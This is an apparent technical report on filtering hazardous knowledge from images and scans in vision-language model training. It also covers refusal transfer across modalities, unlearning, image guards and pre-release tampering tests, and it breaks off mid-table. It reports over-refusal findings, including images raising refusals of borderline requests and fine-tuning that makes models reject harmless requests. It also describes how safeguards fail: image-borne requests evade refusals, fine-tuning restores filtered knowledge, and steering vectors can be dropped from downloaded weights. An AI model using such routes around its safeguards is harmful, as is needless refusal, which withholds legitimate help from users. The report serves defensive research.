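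Transcribing a billion pages would cost a modest $165,000 to $200,000. The lower total assumes that Poznanski and colleagues' figure for olmOCR 2 means $165 per million pages, and the higher uses Ai2's upper limit of $200 per million. If a chip costs $3 an hour, $165,000 buys 55,000 hours of computing, or about nine days on 250 chips. The transcripts would contain roughly 690 billion tokens, more than O'Brien and colleagues used to train each of their models, so the developer could also train on the harmless ones. Charts cost more per image. Reading 1,000 World Bank charts once with Qwen3-VL cost $0.63, and at that rate the 13 million or so plots and charts in BIOMEDICA would cost a little over $8,000.

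The filter usually misses an image because the transcript is wrong or incomplete, especially when the image is a chart without printed values. It can also miss a perfect transcript if it judges the transcript alone. A table that reads "28, 105" contains no listed term, so the filter should judge each transcript together with the caption and the article. Transcription works best on scans and tables, because most of their meaning is in the words and numbers on the page.

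### Classifying images directly

A vision model can label or score each image directly. It outputs a few tokens, compared with several hundred for a page transcript, so it should need less compute than transcription by a model of the same size.

Developers already use classifiers to sort very large image collections. Friedrich, Helff and colleagues (2026), in *No Safe Dose*, labelled 7.94 million images as safe or unsafe with LlavaGuard, a seven-billion-parameter classifier running on four graphics chips. Xu, Turki and colleagues (2026), in *Apertus v1.5 Technical Report*, used a model with only 450 million parameters to sort training images into types such as documents, charts and medical pictures. The image data for the smaller of their two models alone came to 821.6 million samples. *Trust the Model* (2025) presents a compact vision-language model that scores captions on how well they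 fit their pictures and how fluently they read. It is designed to remove poor data rather than hazards, but the method would also suit a hazard classifier given enough labelled examples, which would have to come from proxy knowledge.

A classifier is likely to miss figures that are restricted because of what their numbers mean. For example, a chart of dough rising times looks much like a chart of battery life at different temperatures. LlavaGuard's nine categories include weapons and criminal planning, but a model that recognises a picture of a weapon won't necessarily recognise a table of measurements. Classifying each picture separately has another limit, because models can combine information from several training images that look harmless individually, as Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2025) found in *VLMs Can Aggregate Scattered Training Patches*.

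Direct classification is most useful for photographs and diagrams, because a transcript would lose most of their content. A small classifier can also pick out the images worth transcribing.

### Removing every figure of a flagged document

A developer can also use the text filter to screen figures, deleting every figure from any article it flags, including copies in other datasets. This takes almost no computing, but it discards harmless figures along with restricted ones. BIOMEDICA has about 6 million articles with about four images each, so a filter that flagged 2% of the articles would remove about 480,000 images.

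The method misses a paper on ovens that contains a chart of rising times but never mentions dough in its text. It also fails when a dataset no longer links figures to their articles. It is most useful for collections of figures and captions, because many captions are too short for a text filter to judge.

### Excluding whole sources

The crudest filter uses only a list of websites, journals or datasets. Casper and colleagues describe blocking known risky sources as common but not standardised. How much the filter removes depends heavily on whether it keeps or removes unassessed sources by default.

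Xu and colleagues ran into this problem when they tried to respect website owners who had opted out of automated collection. Excluding those owners' pages from MINT-1T, a large dataset of web pages with their images, removed roughly 2% of the data. Keeping only the domains listed in an existing database of such preferences would have removed about 96%. A developer who admits only vetted sources for safety reasons can expect a similar loss, since any list that people have checked will omit most of the web.

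A filter that excludes images by source most often misses copies. Someone may repost a chart from an excluded journal on another site, and some datasets record only the address of the service that hosts the image. Xu and colleagues note that they cannot apply opt-outs to such datasets, because the host usually doesn't own the content. Excluding a whole source makes sense when it consists mainly of restricted material or when the developer can neither trace nor screen its images.

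### Combining the designs

A sensible order puts the cheap steps first and keeps documents whole until the filter has judged them.

1. Exclude sources that are mostly restricted, or that the developer cannot trace or screen.
2. Give every remaining image a provenance record before any software separates figures from articles.
3. Sort the images by type with a small vision model.
4. Transcribe pages, tables and charts, and send photographs and diagrams to an image classifier.
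5. Run the text filter on each complete document, with its captions, transcripts and supplementary files.
6. If the text filter or the image classifier flags a document, remove its text, page images and figures, along with any captions or questions that a model has generated from them.
7. Apply a fixed rule to every image that the system could not read.

The provenance record links a figure to its article. At a minimum, it needs an identifier for the article, the address of the page where the image appeared, the name and version of the dataset, the caption, and a fingerprint of the image file. It should also store the transcript, the filter's decision, and the version of the content policy in force at the time, so that the developer can find affected images when the policy changes.

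An exact fingerprint changes if someone resizes the picture, so it misses altered copies. A perceptual hash shrinks the picture and summarises its broad pattern, so similar pictures get the same hash. Xu and colleagues used perceptual hashing to remove duplicate photographs, but it also discarded valid document pages, because different pages with the same layout can produce the same hash. They turned it off for later document datasets. A developer who uses perceptual hashing to find copies of a flagged table should compare the transcripts before deleting anything.

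Developers also need to preserve records when they convert images into training data. Xu and colleagues convert each image into numerical codes once and reuse the codes in later training runs. If the codes aren't linked to the original file, a developer could delete an image but still train on its codes.

Reflection labels every stretch of training text with its source document and fixes the order of all the text before training begins. A developer who discovers a restricted article during a run can use such records to check whether the model has already trained on it. Reflection can also change the mixture for the rest of a run without altering the completed part. It built this feature to add new data, but the same approach should allow removals, though it cannot undo what the model has already learned.

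### A rule for unreadable images

A filter that covers images should treat a scan it cannot read as unscreened and exclude it from the training data unless another attempt to read it succeeds.

Reflection has detailed rules of this kind, although it adopted them to keep bad transcripts out of Beam's training data rather than to remove hazards. It discards a document if more than two pages still fail after three retries. It checks for blank or badly faded pages using the image rather than the transcript, because a transcription model sometimes writes text for an empty page. This check found 96.5% of such pages and wrongly removed 0.06% of good ones. Another detector looks for endless repetition in the transcripts, and Reflection discards any document with repetition on more than 10% of its pages. It also discards documents whose average confidence score is below 0.8.

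Averaging confidence scores across a document's pages would be a weak safeguard against hazards. Suppose nine pages of a ten-page document have a confidence of 0.95, and the tenth, which contains the only table, has a confidence of 0.2. The average is 0.875, so the document passes. A hazard filter should apply its threshold to each page, and to each figure if the software scores figures separately.

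For a vision-language model, the developer must remove the page image as well as the failed transcript, because the new model may learn to read pages that the model preparing its training data could not. If the problem is a figure in an otherwise readable article, the developer can delete the figure and keep the text.

### Recall and precision in the invented corpus

Of the 10,000 restricted documents in the invented corpus, 2,000 were scans and 1,000 had the restricted content only in figures. Suppose the developer obtains usable transcripts of 90% of the scans and 60% of the figures, and the text filter catches 95% of those, as it does with readable text. The filter then catches another 1,710 scans (2,000 × 0.9 × 0.95) and 570 documents with restricted figures (1,000 × 0.6 × 0.95).

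| Filter | Restricted documents dealt with | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Text only | 6,650 | 66.5% |
| With transcripts of scans | 8,360 | 83.6% |
| With transcripts of scans and figures | 8,930 | 89.3% |
| With unreadable scans and figures also removed | 9,530 | 95.3% |

The last row assumes that the system recognises every failed transcript, which is optimistic because a model can write a fluent transcript that is wrong. If the system recognised only half of the failures, recall would be 92.3%. The table also leaves out restricted figures that the filter could catch through the article's text. If the filter identified 400 of the 1,000 that way, regardless of whether the figures were legible, recall in the third row would rise from 89.3% to 91.0%.

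Suppose the filter with both kinds of transcript wrongly removes 2% of the 990,000 harmless documents, or 19,800. Precision is then 8,930 ÷ (8,930 + 19,800), or about 31%, so more than two thirds of the removed documents are harmless. Precision is this low because harmless documents outnumber restricted ones by 99 to one. To reach 50% precision, the developer would have to cut the share of harmless documents removed to about 0.9%.

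The rule for unreadable scans has an even lower yield. If 10% of the corpus's 80,000 scans have no usable transcript, the rule removes 8,000 scans to catch 200 restricted ones. Losing the 7,800 harmless scans matters little for most purposes, because faded pages make poor training material, but a developer who wants a model to read old archives may need them.

Expert review would reduce mistakes, but it costs far more than transcription. Checking all 28,730 removed documents at ten minutes each would take nearly 4,800 hours. At a hypothetical $50 an hour, that would cost about $240,000, more than transcribing a billion pages. A developer will probably have to review only a sample and adjust the filter's thresholds accordingly.

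### Evidence from image generators

No test has been done on models that read pages, so the closest controlled evidence comes from *No Safe Dose*, which studies models that produce pictures. Friedrich and colleagues trained the same text-to-image model on datasets with different shares of unsafe images, such as violence, nudity and hateful imagery. Each model generated 10,000 pictures, 9,000 of them from prompts written to elicit unsafe content.

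With no flagged images in the training data, 16.6% of the generated pictures were unsafe. The rate was 20.6% when 1.2% of the training images were unsafe, and 26.4% when 9.6% were. Filtering therefore helped, with no measurable loss of picture quality, but many unsafe pictures remained. Almost all of them came from the adversarial prompts, since every model produced unsafe pictures for only about 1% of the ordinary prompts.

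Friedrich and colleagues then checked whether the filter had missed some unsafe images. They removed every training image that any of four classifiers flagged, which cut the pool by a further 14.7%, but the share of generated images that were unsafe fell only to 13.6%. That share was 23.1% when they trained on filtered real photographs instead of synthetic pictures. They conclude that the model can compose unsafe pictures from things it learned in safe ones. Replacing the component that interprets the prompt with a version trained against unsafe concepts lowered the rate from 16.6% to 9.6%.

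Later training reduced the gain. Friedrich and colleagues fine-tuned each model on a small set of attractive images that all four classifiers had labeled safe. The unsafe share for the model with the cleanest data rose by 8.7 percentage points, to 25.3%. It remained safer than the others, but its lead over the model with the most unsafe data shrank from 9.8 points to 6.9. They suggest this may be because fine-tuning made the models more capable and their pictures more realistic.

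These results carry over only partly to a model that reads. A model can assemble a general kind of picture, such as a violent scene, from familiar parts, but it cannot work out a specific value, such as a rising time of 105 minutes at 28 °C, from unrelated charts. It could come close if the filter left in the neighbouring values of 140 minutes at 24 °C and 85 minutes at 32 °C. Their midpoint is 112.5 minutes, about 7% too high. Friedrich and colleagues' results by category fit this distinction. Unsafe training images strongly affected nudity and sexual content, which require specific visual knowledge, but had no clear effect on hate or self-harm, which depend more on context.

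The erosion from harmless fine-tuning may also be less of a problem for facts. In *Deep Ignorance*, fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text did not restore the filtered models' knowledge. But those models read only text, so a developer who fine-tunes a filtered vision-language model should remeasure its knowledge afterwards.

Diluting unsafe images with safe ones reduced the share of unsafe outputs. The same 96,000 unsafe images led to an unsafe share of 26.2% in a dataset of one million and 20.6% in a dataset of 7.94 million. Relying on dilution is risky when the aim is to keep a model from learning facts. Adding harmless pages to the bread corpus would leave every page with the rising times in place, and the model could still learn from those pages.

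The warning about labels applies to any filter, because a dataset with 0% unsafe images is clean only according to the classifier that checked it. Four classifiers flagged between 9.2% and 19.3% of the images generated by the model with the cleanest training data as unsafe.

### What developers disclose

Public documentation for three recent open-weight releases describes filters for several kinds of content, but none of it mentions screening figures or page images for hazardous knowledge.

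Google's Gemma 4 models can read documents and charts. In its *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026), a disclosure for the EU market, Google says the training images include photographs, diagrams and illustrations. It adds that filtering "may" cover harmful content in text and other modalities, and names pornography, violence and child sexual abuse material. The model card from Google DeepMind, which built Gemma, lists filters for child sexual abuse material and for personal and other sensitive data. It also mentions general filtering for "content quality and safety in line with our policies", which could include hazardous figures, but outsiders can't tell whether it does.

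Apertus 1.5, from ETH Zurich, EPFL and other Swiss institutions, also reads images. Xu and colleagues removed personal information and toxic language from its training text. For images, they mostly relied on whatever filtering each dataset's publishers had done. A network safeguard blocked downloads from certain websites, but they say it "does not constitute a comprehensive scan for sexual or violent content".

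This reliance matters more because of the training method. In the first stage of multimodal training, Apertus learned to predict images that had no captions. A text-only filter cannot screen such data, and earlier experiments suggest that models can learn some facts by being trained to produce images. The risk may be small here, because the image codes preserve fine print poorly and the later stages train the model to predict only text. Xu and colleagues publish a full list of the openly available training datasets, so outsiders could run their own audit. Google's summary describes its sources only in general terms, so outsiders cannot audit them in the same way.

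Beam comes closest to the transcribe-first design, because its developer, Reflection, turns PDFs into text before training. Reflection lists filters for pornographic and similar material and for sensitive personal data. It says future filtering will include detection tailored to individual harms, which suggests that the current version has none. The company already has the transcripts and provenance records, so it could add a hazard classifier without building a new system.

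A developer may filter more than it reports, and it may keep some details private so that people can't work around the filter. But the results of filtering are hard to interpret without basic statistics. Casper and colleagues complain that model cards often omit how much data the developer filtered and how much computing it used to do so. For a model that reads images, a useful card would also give the share of images screened, the filter's recall on scans and figures, and the rule for images the filter could not read.

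### The loss of useful science

One objection to all these designs is that they discard knowledge with legitimate uses. The 19,800 harmless documents removed from the invented corpus are only 2% of the total, but most of them would probably resemble the restricted ones. If the corpus had 50,000 documents about baking and all the harmless documents removed were among them, the model would lose about 40% of its training documents on baking. Its score on a test of general knowledge might barely change.

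*Deep Ignorance* reports that strict filtering left general ability almost intact. That is reassuring about most other subjects, but it is weaker evidence about fields closely related to the restricted one, where a researcher would notice gaps in the model's knowledge.

Filtering smaller parts of a document is a better option. Rathi and Radford filtered individual words rather than whole documents and achieved the same reduction in medical ability with less damage to other abilities. They also found that filtering can work despite errors in the labels, provided that the developer uses enough compute for pretraining. That would help with transcripts, which add more errors. The equivalent for images would be to delete one figure, or cover one panel of it, and keep the rest of the article. Their experiments used only text, so they support this approach to images indirectly at best.

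Sorting documents by subject before filtering them could also prevent some of the loss. Reflection found that a widely used set of quality rules for web text would have removed 80% to 88% of the text in its selected mathematics, code and science pages. It avoided this by sorting pages by subject and choosing separate rules for each. A hazard filter with a single threshold for newspaper articles and chemistry papers could similarly remove too much technical text, although the rules Reflection tested measured quality rather than danger.

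The open-book tests showed that users can also make up part of the loss by giving the model the missing paper, so a baker with the right article would lose little.

On this evidence, the loss seems acceptable for a narrow policy with few errors. The case for accepting it is weaker where harmful and protective uses depend on the same knowledge. Casper and colleagues give the example of offensive hacking and defensive cybersecurity, and they treat the question as open.

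### The censorship objection

A filter that removes dangerous knowledge can remove politically unwelcome knowledge just as well. In *Position*, Ball and Hackemann (2026) make this argument about AI safety methods in general, including pretraining filters. They count a use as misuse if it violates internationally recognised human rights, such as freedom of expression, or serves a few powerful actors at the expense of everyone else.

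Citing the *Financial Times*, Ball and Hackemann report that Chinese AI companies already remove politically "problematic" material from training data and compile lists of forbidden keywords. Chinese state media have also built training datasets from approved content. The effects can spread abroad, because other developers train on the same public text. Ball and Hackemann cite studies in which Western models censored their answers to prompts in Simplified Chinese.

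Filtering the training data is harder to detect than a refusal. When a model refuses to discuss an event, users can tell that someone has set a rule, but a model that never learned about the event just seems uninformed. With filters that read images, developers could also remove photographed leaflets, scanned newspapers and other records that a keyword search of extracted text would miss.

One reply is that censors have easier tools. Ball and Hackemann rate pretraining filters as the most demanding of the methods they compare, because they require access to the training process, great expertise and enormous computing power. Giving a finished model hidden instructions, or blocking its answers with a separate program, requires far fewer resources. This is only partly reassuring, because pretraining filters have the deepest effect, and governments and large AI companies are the most able to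 use them.

Ball and Hackemann consider this work necessary to prevent serious harm, but they also call for a variety of competing models, better audits, public education, and more reflection among researchers on how others might use their methods. Open weights help with variety and audits because people can compare models and add missing material through fine-tuning.

For a hazard filter, the most practical protection is probably a published content policy narrow enough for outsiders to check. The developer could report how many documents it removed in each category and let independent auditors inspect a sample. It could not safely publish the complete list of removals, because a list of the most hazardous documents would help the people the filter is meant to hinder. The public would therefore have to trust the auditors to notice if the developer had added a political category to the technical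 ones.

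## Safeguards added after pretraining and outside the model

Even a good training-data filter misses some restricted documents, and it can't control what users show the model later. After pretraining, developers can train the model to refuse some requests or to unlearn particular facts. Companies that host a model can also check uploads and answers, and publishers can restrict or alter images before anyone trains on them. Safeguards built with text often work less well on images, so developers need to test each one on both.

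### Why refusals may not carry over to images

In *Transfer Safety Awareness for Cross-Modal Safety Drift in Multimodal Large Language Models*, Xiao, Cui and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model still responds safely when the harmful part of a request is in the image instead of the typed text. In their pilot experiment, the model responded safely 98.3% of the time when the harm was in the typed text, but only 53.3% when it was in the image.

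A review of 200 unsafe answers from Qwen3-VL-8B, an open-weight model, found that the model ignored the dangerous element of the image in 37% of them. In the other 63%, it used that element but did not treat it as a reason for caution. Better image reading alone would therefore not fix most of these failures.

Measurements inside the models support the same conclusion. Harmful words in typed requests received 16.23% of the model's attention to the text, while harmful parts of images received 2.98% of its attention to the image. These shares are hard to compare, because an image usually has far more tokens than a question. A better controlled test kept the image and intent the same and changed only whether the typed words were openly harmful. The model's internal representations of the two versions were close in meaning but clearly different in how strongly they pointed towards refusal.

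Readable words in an image can also trigger a refusal. In *Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) put 472 harmful requests to ten open models. They typed some requests openly and, in other versions, paired a neutral question with an image that showed the harmful content as words or as a picture. The table gives refusal rates for five of the models.

| Model | Typed request | Words in an image | Harmful picture |
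|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 97.0% | 95.1% | 89.2% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 94.5% | 99.5% | 89.1% |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 92.3% | 89.2% | 57.8% |
| Qwen3.5-9B-Thinking | 98.5% | 93.9% | 50.8% |
| GLM-4.1V-9B-Thinking | 79.2% | 61.7% | 10.4% |

All ten models refused more often when the image contained words than when it contained a picture. This is fairly encouraging for scanned prose but less so for tables and charts, because the requests tested were openly harmful and a technical table may contain no word that signals danger.

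Li and colleagues found that refusal of typed requests depends heavily on about 88 neurons per model, less than 0.01% of the total. They found no similarly small group for harmful pictures. A safeguard that depends on so few neurons is probably easier to remove from a downloaded model.

Images can also make models too cautious. *The Uncontrolled Variable* (2026) reports that attaching an irrelevant image raised the refusal rate for borderline requests by 23 to 51 percentage points. The effect persisted when the prompt told the model to ignore the image. A fair comparison of typed and photographed requests should therefore include typed requests with an irrelevant image attached.

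### Training on matched examples

The obvious remedy is to train the model on the same request both as text and as an image. In the bread example, the developer would include a typed question about rising times and a photograph of the table with the question "What does this show?", with a refusal as the correct answer to both. The training set also needs similar but harmless examples, such as a table of flour prices with the same question and a normal answer, because the model might otherwise learn to refuse every table.

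Shayegani, Krishna and colleagues (2026), in *Visual Grounding Safety in Vision-Language Models*, tested a similar design but varied the form of the answer instead of the question. They wrote 15,401 harmful requests about images and asked for each answer either in words or as a location marked on the image. Averaged across five models, the refusal rate was 31 to 59 percentage points lower when the request asked for a marked location, depending on the type of harm.

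The team then fine-tuned two open models on a mixture of refusals, harmless requests and ordinary location tasks. For the harmless requests, they used the model's own correct answers to change its normal behaviour as little as possible. They also trained versions of Qwen3-VL-8B with refusals in only one form.

| Refusals in the training data | Harmful requests refused, answer in words | Harmful requests refused, answer as a location | Harmless requests refused |
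|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 78.0% | 9.7% | 15.3% |
| For answers in words only | 86.5% | 1.8% | 27.3% |
| For locations only | 95.6% | 94.2% | 55.0% |
| For both | 92.9% | 96.5% | 24.7% |

Training on text answers alone made the model less likely to refuse to mark a location. Training on locations alone improved both kinds of refusal, but the model then rejected more than half of the harmless requests in MOSSBench, a separate benchmark. Training on both gave similar protection with far fewer needless refusals.

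Even so, the model trained on both forms refused about nine more harmless requests per hundred than the original did. It refused fewer than 4% of harmless requests that resembled the training data, so a developer who tested only on such requests would underestimate the increase in refusals. Shayegani and colleagues consider the increase modest, because two earlier training methods had left a related model refusing 64% and 95% of the harmless requests in MOSSBench.

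Mixing text and images in fine-tuning doesn't always improve safety. *Visual Self-Fulfilling Alignment* (2026) compared fine-tuning on threatening images, on text, and on a mixture. Safety behavior learned from text did not activate when an attack came through an image. The mixture did worse than images alone, with attack success rates 4 to 7 points higher. The paper's explanation is that explicit refusals in the mixture competed with a more general caution the model had learned from the images.

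Another approach leaves the weights unchanged and adjusts the model's activations as it runs. Xiao and colleagues average the activations for typed requests that the model refuses, and subtract the average for image requests that it answers but should refuse. Adding the resulting vector to the activations for an image request moves them closer to those for refused requests. The team then tunes this vector to affect harmless requests as little as possible.

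Xiao and colleagues report that safety improved on several benchmarks while the model stayed useful. *Harnessing Textual Refusal Directions for Multimodal Safety* (2026) likewise found that refusal signals taken from text work on images without any multimodal training data. However, increasing the strength of the added vector made models refuse more safe requests. Anyone who runs a downloaded model can also leave the vector out.

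### Unlearning a fact in both forms

Unlike refusal training, unlearning is meant to leave the model without the answer, so testers have to ask for the same fact in different ways. For the bread page, a text question could be "How long does dough take to double at 28 °C?" The matching image question could show dough beside a thermometer at 28 °C and ask how long the dough will take to double. The picture must not contain the answer, because the model could then read it instead of recalling it.

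*Does Forgetting Transfer Across Modalities?* (Liu, Chen et al., 2026) introduces UNLINK-VL, a benchmark of this kind. It covers 250 subjects, including people, landmarks and organisations, that models can recognise from either a name or a picture. Each of its 11,906 questions about facts to be forgotten has one version that names the subject and another that shows it. The team applied four unlearning methods, using either text alone or text with pictures. The table shows how often Qwen3-VL-8B still answered correctly after the method that removed the most.

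| Unlearning data | Correct on text questions | Correct on image questions |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 85.1% | 82.6% |
| Text only | 49.8% | 71.0% |
| Text with pictures | 62.9% | 45.2% |

Unlearning with text lowered accuracy by 35 points on text questions but by less than 12 points on image questions. Unlearning with images carried over better to text, and this pattern held for all four methods.

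The model still answered almost half the questions in the best case. Its accuracy on related facts that it should have kept also fell, from just over 80% to between 66% and 70%. Rewording the questions brought back some of the forgotten answers.

Two related benchmarks also ask questions in both forms. According to Liu and colleagues, UMU-Bench (2025) mainly uses invented personal profiles, while PPU-Bench (2026) uses real public figures and includes cases where the model should forget only some facts about a person. None of the three benchmarks focuses on values in tables or charts, so the developer of a page-reading model would have to write questions about them.

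Balaji, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *One Modality to Forget Them All*, found the opposite pattern in the older model LLaVA-1.5. Harmful image requests succeeded only 0.4% of the time after unlearning with text, while harmful typed requests succeeded 13.9% of the time after unlearning with images. The two studies used different models and also measured different things. Balaji and colleagues trained models to give a fixed refusal to harmful requests, so their results may show how well refusal spreads rather than whether the models lost the knowledge.

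Their further tests support this reading, because more than half of the suppressed behaviour returned when the same requests appeared in a different visual form. Balaji and colleagues therefore estimate which blocks of the model most affect results in the other form and concentrate the unlearning there. This lowered the success rate of typed requests from 13.9% to 1.4%. The method needs a few examples in the other form to choose the blocks, but none for training. A survey by Lin, Jia and colleagues (2026), *On the Robustness of Machine Unlearning for Vision-Language Models*, concludes that current unlearning methods often hide knowledge rather than fully remove it.

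How well unlearning works also depends on how the model learned a fact. In *Quantifying Cross-Modality Memorization in Vision-Language Models*, unlearning with written descriptions was applied to models that had learned facts from images. It lowered their accuracy mostly on descriptions and barely on images. If a scan gets past a text-only filter and the model learns from it, unlearning with text may therefore leave that knowledge largely in place.

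Unlearning also does little about pages that a user supplies. Liu and colleagues tested some versions of UNLINK-VL's models for general ability, and scores on reading text in images changed by at most 0.7 points. A model trained to unlearn the rising times could probably still read them from a photograph.

### How image guards work

An image guard is a guard model that examines pictures. Google's ShieldGemma 2 has four billion parameters and takes an image and a written rule. Its score is the probability it gives to "Yes" as the answer to whether the image breaks the rule. The operator chooses the score above which to block an image.

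Google's *ShieldGemma model card* gives rules for sexually explicit content, dangerous content, and violence and gore. On a measure that combines precision and recall, the guard model scored 93.7 out of 100 for dangerous content, compared with 84.2 for the general model it is based on. The test had about 500 synthetic examples per rule. Google warns that the guard model is highly sensitive to how the operator words the rule.

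*SafeVision* (Xu, Pan and colleagues, 2025) is an image guard model that can return a label alone, for speed, or add an explanation that a reviewer can check. The team trained it in rounds. After each round, they examined its mistakes, used GPT-4o to add missing categories to the policy, and had several models vote on which training images to keep. The final model classified 92.0% of images correctly on one of the team's own benchmarks and 91.3% on another. It takes roughly 300 milliseconds per image.

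The categories in these benchmarks include violence, weapons, self-harm, alcohol and identity cards. A viewer can recognise most of these from the objects in a picture, but judging a restricted table requires a guard to read the values and understand why they matter.

ShieldGemma's rule on dangerous content covers material that helps someone build explosives, so its wording would include a page of instructions. SafeVision accepts new categories in its prompt, so an operator could add "tables that give rising times with temperatures". But the published scores come from general collections of harmful images and don't show how well either guard would apply such rules to technical tables. Both guards are small, and Qwen3-VL-8B, a model of similar size, answered only about a third of LAB-Bench's table questions correctly.

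Amazon has used a more relevant test, though on a general model rather than a guard. *Evaluating Nova 2.0 Lite model under Amazon's Frontier Model Safety Framework* (2026) describes questions about pictures of chemical structures, some noisy, which specialists had collected. The model had to recognise the chemical, assess its hazards and judge whether a response was appropriate. A guard for technical pages needs a similar test, with proxy knowledge in place of the most sensitive material.

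### Checking uploads on a hosted service

A host can cover more cases by checking the image, a transcript of it and the model's answer. When a user uploads a page, the service transcribes it while an image guard examines the image. A text guard then reads the transcript together with the user's question and earlier conversation. If neither guard flags anything, the main model writes an answer. The service holds the answer back until a final check has compared it with the question and the transcript.

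| Upload from the bread example | Image check | Transcript check | Answer check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scan of the table | Probably passes it | Can recognise the subject and the values | Can catch the values if the transcript was wrong |
| Chart without printed values | Probably passes it | May see only the title and axis labels | Can catch the values if the model states them |
| Photograph of dough beside a thermometer | Can recognise the scene | Sees little except the temperature | Can catch the rising time if the model supplies it |

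The check on the model's answer should include the question, because an answer like "105 minutes" can't be judged without it. The check should also cover marked locations and other structured outputs, since Shayegani and colleagues found that the models they tested refused less often in those formats. If the service can't read an upload, it should prompt the user for a clearer image rather than treat an empty transcript as harmless.

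Transcription takes little compute, but false alarms could be a serious problem. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a service receives a million uploads a day, of which 100 are restricted. If each of the three checks wrongly flags 0.5% of harmless uploads, and the checks rarely flag the same ones, the service will flag about 15,000 harmless uploads a day. Even if it also catches 90 of the restricted uploads, only about one flag in 170 will be correct. The host would do better to send flagged uploads to a slower, more accurate model than to block them all.

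The host also has to decide what it wants to prevent. If the user already has a page, refusing to transcribe it achieves little and will frustrate students and librarians. Blocking detailed explanations of a restricted procedure makes more sense. Researchers have tested the parts of this design separately, mostly on other kinds of content, so its recall on restricted pages is unknown.

### What a guard is worth after an open release

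External checks protect only the services that choose to run them, so developers should not count them as a reason the weights themselves are safe to release.

Casper and colleagues nevertheless call such tools very valuable to release alongside open models. Many people use an open model through a company's website or app, and that company may have no safety team. If the developer supplies a tested guard, a content policy and recommended thresholds, the company can start with those and adjust them to its users, since a children's homework service and a chemistry laboratory would reasonably choose different settings.

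A separate guard also helps companies that fine-tune the model, because fine-tuning can weaken the model's own safeguards but leaves the guard unchanged. They still need to retest the whole service, because a fine-tuned model may produce answers in formats that were rare in the guard's training data.

### Protecting images at the source

Publishers and archives can act before an image reaches any model. The simplest method is to control access, either by requiring readers to register or by sharing sensitive figures and supplements only with approved researchers. If this works, it blocks all three routes, but it also slows legitimate research and does nothing about copies that are already public.

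A notice asking AI companies not to use a public page is much weaker. Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *To See is Not to Learn*, cite reports that OpenAI transcribed more than a million hours of YouTube videos without permission from the creators or the platform. They propose altering the data so that models learn little from it.

MMGuard adds faint noise to each image and a few extra words to the accompanying text. It chooses both so that a model in training can predict the right answer from these alterations without learning from the content. The model then does worse on clean images, which lack this shortcut. MMGuard prepares the alterations using several models at once so that they also work on other models.

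MMGuard's protection was strongest when the team knew which model would be trained on the altered data. The team also used DocVQA, a set of questions about document images, to test five models that had not been used to prepare the alterations. Training on data altered by one version of MMGuard left these models 4 to 8 points less accurate than training on clean data. One of them, Llama 3.2 11B, scored 2.5% before fine-tuning, 69.0% after training on clean data and 63.5% after training on altered data. Some of that gain may come from learning the expected answer format, but the altered data was still useful for training.

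Cleaning both the images and the text before training reduced the loss to less than 4 points. With the extra words, a panel of three people and three language models rated the naturalness of the text at about 2.0 out of 3, down from 2.86. Scientific publishers are unlikely to accept odd words in their captions.

Zhao and colleagues designed MMGuard to interfere with fine-tuning, not to stop a model from reading a page. People can still read the altered images, and a vision-language model probably can too, so someone could transcribe them and train on the text. The method may discourage large-scale copying of ordinary pictures, but it is a poor substitute for controlling access to restricted technical material.

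## Testing a multimodal model before releasing its weights

A developer can't recall published weights, so it has to find serious gaps before release. It needs to test what the model knows, what the model can do with a page a user supplies, and how the results change when someone modifies the weights.

### The test sequence

The testers first need a copy of the model that no longer refuses requests, like the version of gpt-oss that OpenAI used to compare biology scores. Otherwise they could mistake a refusal for a gap in knowledge. They should also test the release version, because most people will use it.

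Testing begins with closed-book questions, which check what the model knows from its weights alone. A low score is hard to interpret without a control. If the model fails questions about dough, the restricted topic, but answers equally hard questions about pastry, it probably lacks the restricted knowledge. If it fails both, it may just be weak. A score well above chance means the filter missed something or the model can infer the answers from the remaining training data.

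The testers then repeat the questions with the source attached, first as typed text and then as a page image. In an invented example, a filtered model scores 27% closed-book, 90% with the passage typed out, 82% with a photograph of the table and 58% with a chart that has no printed values. The filter has kept the facts out of the weights, but a user who supplies the page can still get most of the answers. The eight-point drop from typed text to photograph probably comes from misreading, since the model could use the same information as text. To check this, the testers can ask the model to transcribe the photograph and then answer from the transcript.

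The low score on the chart offers little protection, because a user could read the chart with another model and type in the numbers. Any model that reads pages well will get a high open-book score, so a high score isn't a reason to withhold a model. The testers should compare the score with those of existing open models on the same pages. They should also include questions that require more than reading a value, such as how to adjust the recipe for a colder kitchen.

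Finally, the testers should repeat all of these tests after tampering with the model. They should fine-tune one copy on harmless documents, another on text containing the proxy knowledge, and a third on page images containing the same knowledge. The copy trained on images matters because an attacker with a collection of scans might skip transcription. The testers should measure each copy at several points during fine-tuning and compare it with an unfiltered model to find out how much data and computing an attacker would need to close the gap. For the biology models that Wei and colleagues tested, 50 steps of fine-tuning were enough.

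Finally, the testers should give the fine-tuned copies the source page. No defence in *Deep Ignorance* withstood that combination, so the developer should expect a high score and treat it as an estimate of the most help the model could give.

| Test | What a low score suggests | What a high score suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Closed-book, refusals removed | The knowledge is missing, if the control questions went well | The filter missed the knowledge, or the model can infer it |
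| Open-book, typed passage | The model can't use the information, or a safeguard is still disrupting it | Filtering gives little protection once a user has the text |
| Open-book, page image | The model reads the page badly, if it did well with typed text | A photograph works about as well as typed text |
| Closed-book after fine-tuning | An attacker would need more data or computing than the testers used | An attacker can restore the knowledge for the cost of this run |

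### An experiment that isolates figures

If a filtered model does well on closed-book questions, the developer can't tell from the score alone whether it learned the answers from figures. To find out, the developer needs to compare models that differ only in how their training data was filtered.

Invented facts make the cleanest test because they cannot already be elsewhere in the training data. The developer could make up 1,000 yeast strains, each with its own rising time, and write ten short articles about each. For a random half of the strains, the articles would give the rising time in a sentence. For the other half, they would give it only in a chart or a scanned table, with nothing in the caption or text that reveals it. Because the split is random, neither half should contain harder facts than the other.

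The developer trains one model on everything, one on data that has been through a text-only filter, and one on data that has been through a filter covering images. All three have the same design and the same amount of training, so harmless material has to replace whatever the filters remove. Each model then answers one question per strain, with four options and no picture. The options should be similar in length and form so that the model can't pick the right one by its appearance. With 500 questions in each cell and 25% as chance, the invented results might be:

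| Training data | Facts found in text | Facts found only in figures |
|---|---|---|
| No filter | 60% | 55% |
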